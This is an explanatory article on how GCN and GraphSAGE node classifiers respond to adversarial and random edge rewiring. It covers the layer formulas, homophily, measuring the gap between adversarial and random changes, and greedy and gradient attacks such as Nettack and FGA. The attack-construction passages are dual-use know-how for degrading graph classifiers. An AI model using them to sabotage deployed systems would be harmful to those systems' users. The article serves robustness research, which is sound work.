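# How GCN and GraphSAGE node classifiers respond to adversarial and random edge rewiring

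## What do GCN and GraphSAGE compute, and what does rewiring change?

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which consists of nodes, edges that join pairs of nodes, and usually a list of numbers for each node, called its features. One of the most common uses of GNNs is node classification, which means predicting a class for each node from its features and connections. Two standard models for this are the graph convolutional network (GCN), from 2016, and GraphSAGE, from 2017. Both predict a node's class partly from its neighbours, so changing the edges can change the prediction even if the node's own features stay the same.

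An adversary who selects edges to cause errors can lower accuracy much more than the same number of random changes. The difference between the two accuracies, called the adversarial-random gap, measures how much of the damage comes from the choice of edges rather than the number changed.

### A citation network as a graph

*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the GCN and tested it on citation networks, where each node is a document and each edge a citation. One of these, Cora, has 2,708 papers in seven classes. Each paper's features are 1,433 numbers that record which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in it. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of the citations, trained the model with the labels of 20 papers per class (140 in all) and measured accuracy on 1,000 others. The GCN classified 81.5% of them correctly. A plain network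 that used the features but not the citations classified 55.1% correctly, so using the edges raised accuracy by about 26 points on this graph.

A graph with $N$ nodes and $F$ features per node can be written as a feature matrix $X$, with one row per node and one column per feature, and an $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$. The entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. Since the edges have no direction, $A_{uv}=A_{vu}$.

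Five papers are enough to do the arithmetic by hand. Let papers 1, 2 and 3 belong to a class called red, and papers 4 and 5 to a class called blue. The vocabulary has two words. Red papers contain only the first, so their features are (1, 0); blue papers contain only the second, so theirs are (0, 1). The citations are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, which gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0&0\\1&1&0&1&0\\0&0&1&0&1\\0&0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

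### The GCN layer

A GCN is a stack of layers, and each layer replaces every node's row of numbers (its representation) with a new one. Kipf and Welling's rule is

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the representations that enter layer $l$, one row per node, and $H^{(0)}=X$. The matrix $\tilde A=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix with a self-loop added at every node. A self-loop is an edge from a node to itself, and it includes the node's own features in its sum. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde d_v$ is the degree of node $v$ (its number of neighbours) plus one for the self-loop. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

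For a single node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$ the same rule reads

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\,\tilde d_u}}\;h_u^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

The layer adds up the rows of the node and its neighbours, each with a weight that depends only on the degrees of the two nodes involved. This normalisation is partly meant to keep the computation numerically stable. Kipf and Welling note that the multiplying matrix in an earlier form of the rule could have eigenvalues as large as 2, so applying it layer after layer could make the numbers explode.

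Take paper 3, which has three neighbours, so $\tilde d_3=4$. Its neighbours 1, 2 and 4 have two neighbours each, so their value is 3. Paper 3's own row gets the weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot4}=0.25$ and each neighbour's row gets $1/\sqrt{4\cdot3}\approx0.289$. To keep the arithmetic visible, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which changes nothing; ReLU changes nothing either, because no number is negative. The first entry of the output is then $0.25+0.289+0.289\approx0.827$, from the three red papers, and the second is 0.289, from paper 4. (The weights sum to about 1.12. People call this an average, but only loosely.)

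GCN multiplies a node's own features and its neighbours' features by the same weight matrix $W$ and adds them together, without marking which part of the sum came from where. Kipf and Welling list this among their limiting assumptions and suggest using $\tilde A=A+\lambda I$ for some datasets, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the self-loop. The usual GCN keeps $\lambda=1$.

### The GraphSAGE layer

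GraphSAGE keeps the two parts separate. With the mean aggregator, the version that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, write out beside the GCN, a layer computes

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\left[\,h_v^{(l)}\;\Big\Vert\;\frac{1}{d_v}\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(l)}\right]W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $d_v$ is the degree of $v$ without any self-loop and the double bar stands for concatenation, that is, writing the second row of numbers after the first. For paper 3 the first half is its own row, (1, 0). The second half is the plain mean over papers 1, 2 and 4, which is (0.667, 0.333). With identity weights again, the output is (1, 0, 0.667, 0.333).

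The weight matrix now has twice as many rows as before. Its upper half multiplies only the node's own representation, and its lower half only the neighbours' mean. If a node's neighbours are a poor guide to its class, training can shrink the lower half and keep the upper one. A GCN can't adjust the two separately, because the node degrees fix the proportions in which it mixes them.

GraphSAGE can also average over a random sample of neighbours, drawing a fixed number for each node at each layer. This limits the computation when some nodes have thousands of neighbours. Suppose the sample size is two. Paper 3 has three neighbours, papers 1, 2 and 4, so there are three equally likely draws. Drawing papers 1 and 2 gives the mean (1, 0), while drawing 1 and 4, or 2 and 4, gives (0.5, 0.5). The average over the three draws is the full mean of (0.667, 0.333), but any single pass gives either (1,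 0) or (0.5, 0.5). Sampling therefore adds noise to predictions, and an inserted edge affects a prediction only in the passes that draw it.

### Two layers, two steps

After one layer a node's representation contains its neighbours' features. After two it contains the features of their neighbours as well, because the rows that the second layer adds up have already absorbed a neighbourhood each. Kipf and Welling's classifier has this depth:

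$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

The softmax function turns each node's final row into probabilities, one per class. Two or three layers worked best in experiments on the citation networks.

Paper 1's neighbours are both red, and the first GCN layer gives it (0.955, 0), where the second number is the blue value. A second layer with identity weights gives (0.876, 0.083). The 0.083 comes from paper 4, two steps away, whose features reach paper 1 through paper 3 with weight 0.289 × 0.289. Paper 5 is three steps away, so its features contribute nothing. The edge 4–5 still has a small effect, because it raises paper 4's degree and so lowers the weight on the edge 3–4. Without the edge 4–5, the 0.083 would be 0.102.

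A changed edge can therefore alter a node's prediction in a two-layer GCN only if at least one of its ends is within two steps of the node. In a two-layer GraphSAGE model with the mean aggregator, one end must be the node itself or a direct neighbour, because the formula for updating a node does not use other nodes' degrees. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding harmful changes by evolutionary search, uses this fact to exclude more distant changes before the search begins.

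### Homophily

Mixing a paper with its neighbours helps most when the neighbours tend to share its class. Homophily measures this as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class:

$$h=\frac{|\{\{u,v\}\in E : y_u=y_v\}|}{|E|}$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $y_v$ the class of node $v$. In the five-paper graph every edge except 3–4 joins papers of one class, so $h=4/5=0.8$. Cora is close to that: Maji, Gaur and Durai (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Features*, give it 0.810. A graph with low homophily is called heterophilous. Their example at the other extreme is Roman-Empire, a graph of the words in a Wikipedia article. Its edges join words that stand next to each other or depend on each other grammatically, its classes are syntactic roles, and its homophily is 0.043.

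The number needs a baseline. If edges ignored the classes altogether, and the classes were of equal size, Zhu and colleagues point out that $h$ would come to one divided by the number of classes: 0.5 for two classes, about 0.14 for Cora's seven. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, consider this a serious flaw for comparing datasets, and recommend adjusted homophily in its place:

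$$h_{adj}=\frac{h-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2}{1-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2}$$

Here $\bar p(k)$ is the share of all edge ends that belong to class $k$. The subtraction removes the agreement expected by chance, and the division keeps the maximum at 1. Cora still scores 0.771. The five-paper graph drops from 0.8 to 0.52 because seven of its ten edge ends are red, so much of the red-to-red agreement would be expected by chance.

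### Edge flips, rewiring and budgets

An edge flip inserts or deletes one edge. In the adjacency matrix, it changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0 in both mirror-image positions, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues write the altered graph as $A\oplus P$, where $P$ has a 1 in every position that switches.

Rewiring replaces one edge with another, so it counts as two flips. *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines it as deleting the edge between a first node and a second, then joining the first to a third node that is exactly two steps away from it. The paper studies the classification of whole graphs, but the operation is the same for node classification. Rewiring is attractive to an adversary because it keeps the number of edges and the total degree constant, so counting edges does not reveal the attack. The degrees of individual nodes can still change.

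The budget is the number of edge changes allowed. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of such attacks on GNNs, wrote it as a limit $\Delta$ on the total difference between the old graph and the new. For edges alone this is

$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta$$

with $A'$ the altered matrix. They also allowed changes to the features, which count against the same $\Delta$. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, still use this definition.

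Two results reported at a 5% budget may not describe the same amount of change. On Cora, 5% is about 264 flips if the graph has 5,278 edges, the count in Maji and colleagues, and about 271 if it has the 5,429 that Kipf and Welling list, but that difference is too small to matter. The unit makes a larger difference. Ma and colleagues set their budget as a share of the edges but count rewirings, each of which is two flips, so 5% would permit about 528 flips. Akhondzadeh and colleagues take their percentage only of the edges that touch the nodes under attack, which on most test sets are fewer than the edges in the whole graph.

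### One edge replaced

We now replace paper 1's citation link to paper 2 with one to paper 4. Paper 4 was two steps from paper 1, so the change meets Ma and colleagues' strict definition of rewiring, and it counts as two edge flips. Homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and adjusted homophily from 0.52 to 0.17. The table shows the output of one layer before and after the change, with identity weights both times.

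| Paper | GCN before | GCN after | GraphSAGE before | GraphSAGE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (red) | (0.955, 0) | (0.622, 0.289) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 (red) | (0.955, 0) | (0.854, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| 3 (red) | (0.827, 0.289) | (0.892, 0.250) | (1, 0, 0.667, 0.333) | (1, 0, 0.667, 0.333) |
| 4 (blue) | (0.289, 0.742) | (0.539, 0.604) | (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0.667, 0.333) |
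| 5 (blue) | (0, 0.908) | (0, 0.854) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

The rewiring changes every row of the GCN's output. Papers 1 and 4 now have each other's features in their sums. Paper 3 kept all three of its neighbours, but its output changes too, because paper 2's degree fell from 2 to 1 and paper 4's rose from 2 to 3, which changed the weights on edges that the rewiring left in place. Paper 3 comes out slightly redder than before, which shows that a rewiring can help some nodes while hurting others.

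GraphSAGE's output changes only in rows 1 and 4, and only in the half that holds the neighbours' mean. Paper 2 also lost a neighbour, but its remaining neighbour has the same features as the lost one, so the mean does not change. The half that holds each paper's own features is the same in every row, because first-layer features do not depend on edges. Zhu and colleagues argue that this gives the model some protection. From the second layer on, the two halves are less separate, because a node's own representation already includes the first layer's mean.

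The rewiring flips no labels in this example. It changes paper 1's output after the second GCN layer from (0.876, 0.083) to (0.620, 0.343), so paper 1 is still classified as red. Paper 4 comes closer to an error because its blue entry exceeds its red entry by 0.37 before the rewiring and by 0.06 after it.

### Before or after training

The recomputation is an example of evasion, which means changing the graph after training while the model's weights stay fixed. Poisoning means changing the graph before training, so the model learns a different $W$ from the altered graph. Poisoning is harder to plan because the adversary has to anticipate how each change will affect training. Ngo and colleagues measure both on the same altered graph by first running the model they have already trained, then training a new one on that graph and running it.

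Which of the two makes sense depends on what the model has access to during training. In transductive learning, the training graph already includes the nodes to classify, with their features and edges but without their labels. In inductive learning, the model trains on one part of the graph and later classifies nodes that were not in it. For example, the task is transductive if paper 5 is in the training graph without a label. It is inductive if the model trains on papers 1 to 4 and paper 5 is added afterwards with its link to paper 4. GraphSAGE was designed for the inductive case, but neither model's formula contains node-specific weights, so a trained GCN can process new nodes too. GCN is commonly tested transductively mostly out of habit. Ngo and colleagues test both models transductively, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

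Evasion attacks fit poorly with transductive learning. Zügner and colleagues objected in 2018 that a transductive model has to train on the manipulated graph anyway, which makes the attack a poisoning attack. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) adds that a model that has seen the whole clean graph during training could store it and use the stored copy at test time instead of the graph it receives. The model would then be perfectly robust to evasion without losing accuracy, but it would be no better at handling altered edges. Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid the problem by using an inductive setup. They train on a subgraph, validate on a larger one that contains it, and attack only the full graph.

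## How is the gap between adversarial and random changes measured?

Measuring the gap between adversarial and random changes requires at least two altered copies of the same graph, one with edges chosen by an adversary and one with edges chosen at random. The model, the test nodes and the number of changes must be the same for both copies, because any mismatch would also affect the difference in accuracy.

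### The protocol

Ngo and colleagues published a procedure for comparing attacks in May 2026. With random controls added, the same procedure measures the gap:

1. Divide the nodes at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Select a model. Train every candidate configuration (number of layers, learning rate and so on) on the unaltered graph and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the validation nodes.
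3. Train the selected configuration again from new random starting weights, and record its accuracy on the unaltered graph.
4. Fix a budget of Δ edge flips.
5. Build one adversarial graph within that budget, and several random controls with the same number of flips.
6. Run the trained model on each altered graph (evasion), or train a new one there first (poisoning).
7. Repeat with other starting weights, other splits and other budgets. Then plot accuracy against budget, with one curve for the adversary and one for each kind of control.

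Ngo and colleagues use five splits and three sets of starting weights per split, so most of their figures are averages over 15 runs. They use only unaltered graphs in step 2, because a configuration chosen for its accuracy under attack would already include some defence.

The choice in step 6 between evasion and poisoning can decide the result. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, designed an attack for poisoning and tested it in both settings on Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, changing 25% of the edges. A GCN trained on the clean graph classified 85% of the nodes correctly on that graph and 83% on the altered one (evasion). A GCN trained on the altered graph classified fewer than half correctly (poisoning). Testing this attack only as evasion would show almost no gap, so evasion and poisoning tests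 each need an attack designed for that setting.

### The formula

Let $\mathrm{acc}(f,G)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on graph $G$. With $K$ splits, $R$ sets of starting weights and $M$ random controls for each trained model, the gap at budget Δ is

$$\mathrm{gap}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{acc}\left(f_{k,r},G^{\mathrm{rand}}_{m}\right)-\mathrm{acc}\left(f_{k,r},G^{\mathrm{adv}}\right)\right]$$

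For poisoning, $f_{k,r}$ is a model newly trained on the graph in question. The subtraction inside the square brackets is within a single split, so if a split has unusually easy test nodes, they raise both terms and their effect mostly cancels out.

The whole loss of accuracy under attack then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{adv}}=\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rand}}\right)+\mathrm{gap}$$

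The gap is the error under an attack minus the error under a control that changes the same number of edges. In Zügner and Günnemann's main experiment on Cora-ML, the GCN misclassified 16.6% of the nodes on the clean graph. When 5% of the edges were changed before training, it misclassified 18.0% under a partly random control called DICE and 24.5% under their strongest attack. The attack therefore raised the error by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the control, which leaves a gap of 6.5.

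The formula averages over the random controls. Drawing a thousand of them and keeping the most damaging would be a mistake, because searching random graphs for the worst one is itself a crude attack. The plot should show the spread of the random accuracies as a band around their mean.

### What counts as random?

There are several ways to draw edges by chance, and the gap means something different under each.

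The simplest control picks pairs of nodes uniformly at random and flips them. Real graphs have edges between very few of their possible pairs, so nearly every flip adds an edge. Cora-ML's 2,810 nodes form about 3.95 million pairs, and only 0.2% of those have edges. A budget of 5% of the edges is 399 flips, of which on average fewer than one is a deletion. Even on PolBlogs, a much denser graph of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links, only about 19 of 836 flips would be deletions. Uniform flipping therefore tests the effect of adding random edges and barely tests the effect of removing them.

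Uniform rewiring deletes a random edge and inserts one between a random unconnected pair of nodes, so deletions and insertions are equal in number. Because each rewiring counts as two flips, a control that rewires 5% of the edges has twice the budget of an adversary who flips 5%, and the measured gap is too small. The gap is too large if the adversary rewires and the control only flips.

Degree-preserving rewiring replaces two edges, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b. This takes four flips and keeps the degrees of all four nodes the same. The control is particularly useful for a GCN because its edge weights depend on node degrees. A swap changes a node's neighbours without changing the weight on any edge that stays in place.

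DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") decides at random, for each change, whether to delete or insert an edge. It also picks the edge at random, but it deletes only edges between nodes of the same class and inserts only edges between nodes of different classes. It therefore needs the true class of every node, including the test nodes. Zügner and Günnemann point out that the attacks they compare it with have less information, except for a version of their own attack that they gave the true labels for reference.

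The table shows the calculated effect of a budget of 264 flips, 5% of Cora's edges, under each control. The calculations use the homophily of 0.810 given earlier and the simplifying assumption that the seven classes are equal in size. For the degree-preserving swaps, they use the chance agreement implied by Cora's adjusted homophily.

| Control | Insertions | Deletions | Node degrees | Homophily afterwards |
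|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | about 264 | fewer than 1 | rise on average | 0.778 |
| Uniform rewiring | 132 | 132 | change, with the same total | 0.793 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 132 | 132 | stay the same | 0.794 |
| DICE | about 132 | about 132 | change, with about the same total | 0.785 |

Uniform flips lower homophily the most, although DICE is the only control that uses the labels. With seven equal classes, six in seven random insertions join different classes anyway. Each such insertion lowers homophily by about $0.81/|E|$, while deleting a same-class edge lowers it by only $0.19/|E|$, so DICE uses half of its budget on the weaker change. The control that lowers homophily the most need not lower accuracy the most, but random changes made without any knowledge of the classes can still disturb a homophilous graph quite a lot.

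When the control is uniform random flips, the gap reflects everything an adversary can choose: whether to insert or delete edges, which classes to join and which nodes to use. When the control is random rewiring and the adversary mostly inserts edges, the gap also includes the effect of their different mixes of insertions and deletions. About 80% of the changes made by Zügner and Günnemann's strongest attack were insertions, so a closely matched control would also make about 80% insertions. When the control is DICE, which connects nodes from different classes and disconnects nodes in the same class, the gap is the damage beyond what this strategy causes. Zügner and Günnemann use DICE this way. Their attack tends to make the same kinds of changes but does much more damage, so they conclude that this tendency alone can't explain its effect.

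The random control should also follow the adversary's other constraints. If the adversary can only reconnect a node to others two steps away, as in Ma and colleagues' definition of rewiring, the control should have the same limit. On a homophilous graph, nodes two steps apart share a class more often than random pairs do, so a control that connects nodes anywhere would be harsher than one limited to the adversary's moves.

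### Global and targeted tests

In a global test, the adversary has a single budget for the whole graph, and accuracy is measured over all the test nodes. Zügner and Günnemann run a test of this kind, with 10% of the nodes labelled and the other 90% used for testing. They attack five splits and train each model ten times on each altered graph.

A targeted test attacks one node at a time. Ngo and colleagues give the adversary between one and five edge flips per target, check whether the model still classifies the target correctly, and restore the graph before the next test. They choose targets that the trained model classifies correctly, so under evasion the misclassification rate starts at zero. The gap is the misclassification rate under attack minus the rate under the random control. Under poisoning, a newly trained model may misclassify some targets even when no edges have changed, but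 subtracting the control removes most of that error.

The budgets of the two tests are hard to compare. On Cora, 264 flips have 528 endpoints, or about 0.2 for each of the 2,708 nodes. A targeted test with five flips makes them all at or near a single node, and the average node has only about four neighbours. Random changes do far more harm when they are this concentrated. When Ngo and colleagues attacked each target with five fully random flips, the GCN misclassified 30.4% of the targets on Cora.

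They also designed a stronger control for targeted tests, L1D-RND, which uses neither labels nor a model. For each change, it randomly chooses whether to add or remove an edge at the target. To add one, it randomly samples nodes not yet connected to the target and connects the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours and disconnects the one with the highest influence score, which is the sum of the absolute feature values of that neighbour and of everything connected to it (its L1 norm, hence the name).

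In the five-paper graph, suppose the target is paper 4, which is blue, and L1D-RND has to remove one of its edges. Paper 4's neighbours are papers 3 and 5. Paper 3 and its three neighbours have a total feature value of 4, while paper 5 and its one neighbour have a total of 2. If both are in the sample, L1D-RND removes the edge to paper 3. This makes paper 4 easier to classify, because paper 3 is red and was its only misleading neighbour. L1D-RND finds influential edges but doesn't account for whether removing them makes the target easier or harder to classify.

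L1D-RND still often does more damage than fully random flips. On Cora under evasion, with three flips per target, L1D-RND caused errors on 29.2% of the GCN's targets and 38.9% of GraphSAGE's, compared with 24.3% and 33.6% for fully random flips. Using L1D-RND as the control instead of fully random flips would therefore shrink the measured gap by about five points for either model. The two controls were practically equal with a single flip, and at three flips the standard deviations over the 15 runs are between 5 and 9 points, so one such comparison is weak evidence. Over all the models and graphs in that comparison, L1D-RND was more damaging in 84% of settings. It is a suitable control for testing whether a computationally heavy attack does enough extra damage to justify the computation, but it uses too much information to represent accidental errors in a graph.

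*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) was an earlier attempt at a common test, with public leaderboards. It tests global evasion attacks in an inductive setting on models including GCN and GraphSAGE, and the adversary knows the graph but not the model. In one of its two scenarios, the adversary can change a fixed share of the edges. This scenario includes uniform random changes and DICE alongside the optimised attacks under the same limit, which is what measuring the gap requires. Most of the published results come from the other scenario, in which the adversary adds new nodes.

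The two groups disagree about what else to forbid. Zügner and Günnemann allow no change that leaves a node without edges or noticeably alters the graph's degree distribution, because a defender would spot it. Zheng and colleagues object that this makes little sense for poisoning, since a defender who has the original graph would train on it, and one who doesn't has nothing to compare the degrees with. They limit only the number of changes. For measuring the gap, who is right matters less than whether adversarial and random changes face the same limits, and Zügner and Günnemann did apply theirs to DICE as well.

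### Which nodes to attack

The result of a targeted test depends strongly on which nodes are targeted. Most studies have followed the list that Zügner and colleagues used in 2018: the 10 correctly classified nodes with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest margins, and 20 random ones. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. Ngo and colleagues argue that this list contains too few high-degree nodes. They use 50 targets: 10 with the highest degree, 10 with the lowest degree, 10 with the largest margin, 10 with the smallest margin, and 10 chosen at random.

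The new list lowered misclassification rates by 9.8 points on average. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer, another citation graph, and 15 on PubMed, a larger one with 19,717 papers. It was as much as 27 points in some tests of the GCN on PubMed. High-degree nodes were hard to attack. Across three homophilous graphs and four undefended models, the attacks caused only 5% to 28% of them to be misclassified.

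On Cora, a finer breakdown for three of the strongest attacks gives a rate of 0.88 for nodes with one neighbour, 0.61 for five, 0.31 for ten and 0.18 for fifteen. The rate clearly falls as the number of neighbours grows, though not smoothly (nodes with twelve neighbours are at 0.47, with a very large spread). This may be because the classifiers average over neighbours, and two inserted edges outnumber a single genuine neighbour while five are still a minority beside fifteen.

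Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations overstated both the power of the attacks and the fragility of the models. That seems right for networks with many well-connected nodes. But their own targets aren't a representative sample of a graph either, since a fifth of them come from the ten best-connected nodes, which are well under 1% of Cora. Only the ten random targets can be used to estimate what happens to a typical node, and ten is a small sample. Reporting results for each group separately avoids averaging over this unrepresentative mix.

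A low misclassification rate among high-degree nodes under attack doesn't show that the gap is small, because random changes also harm these nodes less. Zheng and colleagues' results allow the gap to be compared across degrees. They set aside the 5% of nodes with the lowest degrees and the 5% with the highest, split the rest by degree into three equal groups, and draw test nodes from each. On a citation graph of 659,574 papers, when nodes were added, the accuracies averaged over ten models (nearly all with some defence) imply a gap between random and optimised additions of 5.1 points for the low-degree group, 1.4 for the middle group and 0.2 for the high-degree group. These sizes don't carry over to rewiring, which is a different kind of change, but they suggest that the gap shrinks as degree rises.

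### Which model to attack

Many studies attack a model with fixed settings that nobody tuned for the graph at hand. Ngo and colleagues tuned theirs. For GCN and GraphSAGE alike they tried 2,187 configurations on each split, including depths of two to four layers and three ways of combining the neighbours (sum, mean or maximum). What they call GraphSAGE is therefore whichever version did best on the validation nodes, and not always the one with the mean. Of the 453,461 training runs they report, 354,501 went into selecting models and only 98,960 into the attacks. (The rows of their breakdown add up to about 433,000, mainly because the printed total also includes the column of configuration counts, but the proportions hardly change.)

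Tuning changed misclassification rates by about 5 points on average compared with fixed settings. The reported changes ranged from 18.5 points lower to 20.8 points higher. Tuned models were usually more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but some were more robust on PubMed, especially GraphSAGE.

Tuning does not always shift the error rates under the attack and the control by the same amount, so it can change the gap between them. For GraphSAGE on Cora, under evasion with five flips per target, tuning raised the error rate under Nettack, the attack from Zügner and colleagues' 2018 study, by 3.9 points and lowered the rate under the control, L1D-RND, by 14.5. The gap grew by 18.4 points, mostly because the control's error rate fell. On PubMed, under poisoning with the same budget, tuning lowered both rates by about 18 points. The gap stayed nearly the same, although the Nettack rate alone would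 suggest that tuning had made GraphSAGE much harder to attack. Tuning had little effect on the gap for the GCN on Cora, widening it by about 3 points under evasion with five flips.

### The feature-only line

The plot should also include a classifier that uses only the nodes' features. Edge flips can't affect it, so its accuracy is a horizontal line. The edges still help a GNN where its curve is above this line, but where the curve is below it, ignoring them would give higher accuracy.

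Zügner and Günnemann made this comparison on Citeseer, with logistic regression on the features as the baseline. The GCN was more accurate than the baseline on the clean graph, but less accurate after their attack changed 5% of the edges before training (188 of 3,757 in their version of Citeseer).

The line also shows how large the gap is relative to what the edges contribute. In Kipf and Welling's experiment on Cora, the edges added about 26 points of accuracy, so a six-point gap is a modest share. On a graph where the edges add only three points, the same gap would more than cancel their benefit.

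A feature-only baseline copied from another paper may not be comparable, because it needs the same training nodes and the same version of the data as the GNN. A feature-only classifier usually improves with more labels, and versions of a dataset can differ considerably. Citeseer has 2,110 nodes in Zügner and Günnemann's version and 3,327 in the one used by Ngo and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate papers from theirs and replaced the word features with numbers computed by a language model.

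### Why the measured gap is too small

The adversarial curve is supposed to show the worst that Δ flips can do, but no attack is certain to find the worst flips. For 399 flips on Cora-ML the number of possible choices has more than 1,700 digits, so nobody can try them all. Whatever graph $A^{\mathrm{adv}}$ an attack does find,

$$\min_{A'\,:\,\text{at most }\Delta\text{ flips}}\mathrm{acc}(f,A')\;\le\;\mathrm{acc}(f,A^{\mathrm{adv}})$$

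Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the attack may not find the most damaging rewiring. Accuracy under random rewiring has no such bias, since it is an average over random draws, and more draws make it more precise. The measured gap is therefore a lower bound on the true gap, apart from sampling error. A small measured gap may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

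The usual remedy is to run several attacks and keep the lowest accuracy at each budget. Zheng and colleagues take a softer approach for their leaderboard. They sort the accuracies $s_i$ under $n$ attacks from lowest to highest and compute

$$s_w=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i s_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}1/j^2}$$

With five attacks, the most damaging one has 68% of the weight. This makes a ranking less dependent on a single attack. However, the weighted average is higher than the lowest measured accuracy whenever the attacks' results differ, so it is a looser bound on the worst case and would make the gap look even smaller.

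The bound can also be looser for some models than for others. Ngo and colleagues computed nearly all their optimised attacks on a GCN or a simplified GCN as the surrogate, whichever model they then tested. Such attacks fit a GCN better than they fit GraphSAGE. One of them, PR-BCD, was among the best against the GCN on Cora and Citeseer but lost that advantage on models that differ more from its surrogate. Ngo and colleagues note that an attack not adapted to the model under test may do less damage than it could. If GraphSAGE shows a smaller gap than GCN in such a test, part of the difference may come from the surrogate. Only a certificate, a proof that no permitted set of flips can change a prediction, gives an upper bound on the true gap.

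## How does an adversary choose which edges to change?

To build the adversarial graph, an adversary with a budget of Δ flips looks for the altered graph on which the model does worst. Under evasion the trained weights $\theta$ stay fixed, so the problem is

$$\max_{A'\,:\,\text{at most }\Delta\text{ flips}}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(A',X),\,y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $y$ holds the classes of the nodes under attack, and $\mathcal L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The error rate is the most direct choice of loss.

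Under poisoning the weights depend on the altered graph, which adds a second problem inside the first:

$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal L\big(f_{\theta^*(A')}(A',X),\,y\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad\theta^*(A')=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_\theta(A',X)\big)$$

The budget is the same, but the adversary must train a model on each candidate graph to evaluate it. Cora's 2,708 nodes form 3,665,278 pairs, each of which is a possible flip. If one training run takes a second, testing each flip on its own would take 42 days.

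### Too many combinations to try

Evasion needs no retraining, but the number of possible combinations of flips soon becomes too large to test. Cora has 6.7 trillion possible pairs of flips and about 8.2 quintillion triples. A computer that tested a million graphs per second would need 78 days for the pairs and 260,000 years for the triples. For 264 flips, which is 5% of Cora's edges, the number of combinations has 1,207 digits. A targeted attack has fewer combinations but still too many to test, since there are about 1.2 quadrillion ways to choose five flips that all touch one node.

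Every practical attack therefore approximates the best set of edge flips. Some attacks score flips one at a time, some allow edges to have fractional values so that they can use calculus, and some sample combinations of flips and improve the better ones.

### Scoring one flip at a time

Zügner and colleagues' attack, Nettack, is greedy. It scores every permitted flip, makes the best one, scores all the flips again on the new graph, and continues until the budget runs out. It computes the scores on a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU between the layers:

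$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A^2XW\big)$$

Without the ReLU, the two weight matrices merge into a single $W$. The softmax does not affect which class is ahead, so Zügner and colleagues drop it too. For a target node $v$ of class $c_0$, the score of a flip that turns $\hat A$ into $\hat A'$ is

$$s=\max_{c\neq c_0}\big[\hat A'^2XW\big]_{vc}-\big[\hat A'^2XW\big]_{vc_0}$$

This score is the negative of the margin after the flip, so it is positive when the surrogate misclassifies the target. A flip does not change $XW$, so Nettack only has to update the target's row of $\hat A^2$. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time, so Nettack can score thousands of flips exactly without rerunning the surrogate.

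A common shortcut replaces the exact score with a gradient. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives the estimate used by one such attack, FGA (Fast Gradient Attack):

$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{uv}}\cdot M_{uv}$$

where $M_{uv}$ is 1 for an insertion and −1 for a deletion. A single gradient computation gives an estimate for every pair of nodes, but it measures the effect of an infinitely small change in an edge and extends it in a straight line to a whole edge.

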